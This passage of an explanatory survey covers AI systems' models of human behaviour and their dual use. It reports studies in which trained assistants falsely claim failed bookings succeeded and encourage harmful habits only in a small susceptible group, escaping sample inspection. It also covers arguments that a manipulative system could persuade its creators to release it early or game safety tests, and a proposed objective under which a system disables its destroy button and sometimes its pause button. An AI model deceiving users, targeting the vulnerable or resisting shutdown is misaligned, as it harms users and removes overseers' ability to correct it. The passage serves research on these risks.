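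Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a behaviour-cloning model on their games. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A robot tried to infer from this behaviour where the landing pad was. Its estimates improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the clone into its initial model of a nearly perfect player.

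The result is encouraging but narrow. The robot had to infer only one number, and the clone stood in for the real players, so the final model was correct by construction. More recently, Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant used a much less accurate human model and still inferred people's goals well enough to help them, although the goal was always a house and the assistant had that information.

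A small error in the preferences a robot learns can also have large consequences. If the robot misjudges the landing pad's position by a metre, it will land a metre off target, which is harmless on flat ground but dangerous at the edge of a cliff. Hong and colleagues' guarantee covers only the learned preferences, because nobody can put a useful limit on the damage without knowing where the robot will use them.

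## Can an accurate model of people be used against them?

An AI system with a wrong model of people may merge into traffic when it should wait, overrule people who are right, or learn preferences that nobody has. A correct model removes these errors but doesn't make the system safe, because a system that can predict people's mistakes can also choose actions that cause them.

Suppose a customer would be better off by 2 if they cancelled a subscription. With a precision of λ = 1, the logit formula predicts that they cancel with probability 0.88 if they perceive this gap correctly. The company's website can change how large the gap looks. Showing the yearly cost next to how rarely the customer uses the service might make the gap look like 4, which raises the probability of cancelling to 0.98. Hiding the cost and listing everything the customer would lose might make it look like 0.5, which lowers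 the probability to 0.62.

The same human model gives all three predictions. An assistant working for the customer would use it to pick the second page, and a company that earns money from renewals would use it to pick the third. A better estimate of λ helps both equally. For this reason, Critch and Krueger call research on human cognition "dual use". They point out that anyone with a detailed enough model of a person could work out what that person would have to see or hear to adopt a given belief.

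### An adversary trained on a copy of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated this kind of backward reasoning. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of a task. They next trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices by trial and error, which would have taken far too long with real people. They then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

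In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them. The 157 participants chose that square 70 percent of the time. Simulations suggest that the adversary assigned the target square's rewards when people were likely to choose it, and the other square's rewards when they were not. For example, some simulated people tried the other square, got nothing and went back to the target, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

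The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key at a common signal and do nothing at a rare one, which made up a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary chose the order of the signals. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had moved more of the rare signals towards the end, when people make more errors. The effect is modest, but the adversary could control only the order and wasn't given people's responses.

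The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to give back. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A second version was trained to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it produced a significantly smaller gap than either the first version or the random trustee. For example, if someone invested 10 units, it tended to return about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with 20. Dezfouli and colleagues trained both versions against the same network, so one was exploitative and the other fair only because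 their objectives differed.

An accurate model of people also made the exploitation more effective. The researchers trained another adversary for the first task against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. It led Q-learning to the target 73 percent of the time, but the network that imitated people only 58 percent. Even the adversary trained against that network did better against it (76 percent) than against real people (70 percent). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those who supplied the training data. The method also shares a weakness with training on a cloned partner, because an adversary can push people into situations that the data never covered, as they note.

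These experiments are the clearest evidence that a learned model of people can be used against them, because the model was a separate component that the adversary demonstrably used. However, the experiments involved only cents and a few minutes of attention, and the adversary controlled all the feedback people received. That control would be harder to achieve outside a laboratory.

### Learning whom to mislead

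A system can also learn to exploit people even if nobody has built a human model into it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to disapprove when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

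In another setting, users told a chatbot about a harmful habit, such as drug use. Most approved of honest advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged the habit. The researchers gave this second group background descriptions that made them sound dependent and easily led. Even when this group made up only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits and to behave properly with everyone else.

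Some arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it approves of earns 1. The gain of 0.04 is small, but training rewards it, and no policy that treats all users alike can get it. An inspector who reads a random sample of conversations will find nothing wrong in 98 percent of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the chatbot's behaviour either.

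One attempted remedy, mixing conventional safety examples into the training, improved the test scores but had little effect on the behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

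The chatbot learned to tell users apart from cues in the text, without a separate component to predict them, and the effect persisted when the descriptions no longer said that the susceptible users were gullible. We can call this an implicit human model, but a crude one would have been enough, since the chatbot only had to sort people into two groups. The study's main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues thought it would be costly and possibly unethical to repeat the training with real people. Their results therefore show what this kind of training rewards, but not how often real users would give such feedback.

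### Persuasion without a special model of people

Newer studies have tested stronger language models on real people, though these models were instructed to persuade rather than trained on users' approval. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

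| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The shifts are measured against a chat on a non-political topic. During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real charity donations as professional canvassers did.

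The AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more information. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). Some of that advantage should have remained if the AI had understood its partners much better than the debaters did. The results show that the AI influenced people, but they give little reason to think it had an unusually accurate model of each person.

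Other evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. The studies defined personalisation differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

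Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can examine. By this definition, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary was manipulating people, while a system that changes minds with many accurate facts is persuading them.

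Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but it wasn't consistently more successful where it used manipulative tactics more often. The number of such tactics in a transcript is therefore a poor measure of how much a system influences people. Counting them is still worthwhile, because an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even if it fails.

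### The case for leaving people out

One way to prevent the misuse of human models is not to build them. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a case for AI systems with little or no modelling of people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Critch and Krueger list several dangers that also favour avoiding such modelling, though they want research on human models to continue.

The most direct risk is large-scale manipulation. A system with detailed models of human thinking could steer a whole society towards its goals. Even a system that could deceive only a few people might persuade its creators to release it too early. A system that knows people's preferences but doesn't share their goals could also satisfy their short-term wishes to gain their trust, then exploit that trust later.

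Accurate models of people could also undermine safety tests. If an independent institute tests AI systems on simulated people before release, developers with the same simulations can adjust a system until it passes, even though it may not be safe with real people. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest that testers might keep precise human models to themselves. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary illustrates the problem, since it did better against the simulated people it had trained on than against real people.

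These arguments are strongest for systems whose work has nothing to do with human behaviour. A program that searches for better battery materials doesn't need to predict what its operators will believe, and if it can't, it is less able to deceive them.

### Why people are hard to leave out

Many useful systems need a human model. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient, and her intern knows the patient is allergic to it. If the intern assumes the doctor's beliefs are correct, he must conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the allergy has gone. If he considers that she may not know about the allergy, he will ask her. An AI assistant in the intern's place would need the same ability to recognise what the doctor may not know, which would also let it predict which of its own errors she was likely to miss.

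General training may also produce human models that designers didn't intend. A language model learns from text in which people explain, excuse and predict one another, and GPT-4o's inferences about people's preferences closely match those that people make. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from users' approval alone which of them to mislead. To keep such knowledge out, designers would have to restrict both the training data and the feedback, which would rule out most of today's general-purpose assistants. Merely omitting a separate human-model component could make matters worse, because engineers can inspect such a component and limit what has access to it.

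An AI system without an accurate model of people can also harm them. Critch and Krueger mention self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver. A car that ignores human reaction times could do this a second before a crash, too late for the driver to prevent it. A system also needs some estimate of how reliable people's judgement is to decide sensibly when to defer to them.

Together, these replies make a good case against a general ban on human models, but not against the narrower proposals to keep such models out of systems that can work without them and to keep the testers' models away from developers. The merging car and the building assistant can't work without predicting people, so any protection has to come from their objectives.

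### Counting influence as a cost

A system trained to maximise people's approval has an incentive to change the people who give it. One response is to subtract a cost for influence. In its simplest form,

value of an action = payoff − c × (change in the person's preferences that the action causes),

where c sets how much influence matters. The change that an action causes is the difference between what the person will want afterwards and what they would have wanted without it. Nobody can observe the second of these, so the system has to get it from its human model.

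In an example with invented numbers, a video site gains 3 by showing somebody gambling videos. Their interest in gambling, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 2 without the videos and rise to 6 with them. With c = 1, the penalty for this change is 4, so showing the videos is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the site doesn't show them. But if its model wrongly predicts that the person's interest would have risen to 5 anyway, the penalty falls to 1 and the site shows them. A system that learns its human model by trial and error might even come to favour models with such convenient mistakes.

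The formula also penalises changes in preferences that people welcome, such as when a good reading tutor helps children enjoy books. Somebody must decide which changes count. Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation suggests counting only those that bypass a person's reasoning, but a system would need to know how people reason, as well as what they end up wanting, to apply it.

Other forms of exploitation do not change people's preferences. When Williams and colleagues' assistant lied about a booking, the user still wanted the same ticket but falsely believed they had it, so the penalty for that lie under the formula is zero. A penalty on average influence would also miss the targeting of small groups, since a 4-point change in 2 percent of users is an average change of only 0.08 points.

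Researchers have proposed several more sophisticated remedies. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of them prevents harmful influence without unrealistic assumptions, citing a 2024 analysis led by their co-author Micah Carroll.

### Protecting what people are able to do

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different objective. Their system considers many goals that a person might have, rather than trying to learn what the person wants. It estimates how well the person could reach each goal and tries to keep that ability high for everybody over the long term.

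For each possible goal, let C be the probability that the person would reach it if they wanted to, reduced somewhat for delay. With the exponent that Heitzig and Potham favour, the person's power is

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²),

measured in bits. Somebody who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Squaring C gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses.

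Human error enters through C. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options by the logit formula, and the option they want is worth 1 to them and the others 0. Then

C = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + k − 1).

A longer menu allows more goals but makes mistakes more likely. At λ = 2, two options give the person 0.63 bits of power, six give 1.09, and twenty give only 0.65, so the system would offer about six. If it overestimated the person by setting λ to 3, it would offer 19 options, and the person would have 0.69 bits instead of 1.09.

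The same reasoning leads the system to ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and slightly minds delay, asking once before acting raises C from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. A system that assumed people never make mistakes would carry out the order without asking.

To protect those with the fewest options, Heitzig and Potham use a formula for combining people's power that gives the most weight to losses by the weakest. With one setting of the formula, no gain to seven people who each start with 1 bit of power can justify reducing an eighth person's power from 1 bit to 0. This would discourage a system from sacrificing a few susceptible users to please the rest.

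An appendix describes a suitable human model. In any situation, a person acts out of habit, reflecting social norms, with some probability, and otherwise chooses by the logit formula, with a precision that may depend on the situation. People also have beliefs about what others will do, which may be wrong, so the model doesn't assume any kind of equilibrium. Because precision can vary, the system has a reason to create situations in which people think clearly, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did the opposite.

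The proposal ignores people's actual goals, so it doesn't have to infer them, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone. But it needs a model that predicts how a person *would* behave for every goal they might have, including goals nobody has ever seen them pursue. Such a model is hard to build, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate one. In the booking example, the lie would normally count as a loss of power, because a customer who wants to travel ends up without a ticket. If the model assumes customers always check their bookings and catch such lies in time, most of that loss disappears from the calculation.

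An accurate model of people wouldn't remove every reason for the system to deceive them. If people would all benefit from cooperating, but each will cooperate only if they expect the others to, the system might make them believe the others are more cooperative than they are. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest a penalty for differences between people's beliefs and the system's own predictions. They are not sure such deception would be undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased people's power as measured by the formula.

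The proposal has other consequences that many people would reject. In a simplified example, the system usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because they would lose its help for good. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it too often. In one calculation, people have 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it, and there is a real chance that they would press the destroy button if they could. The system then leaves the pause button working only if it expects them to press it at fewer than about one in 11 opportunities. If people would press it at one in 20 opportunities but the system's model predicts one in five, the system disables the button, and people lose the means of correcting the error. No experiment has yet tested the objective on people.
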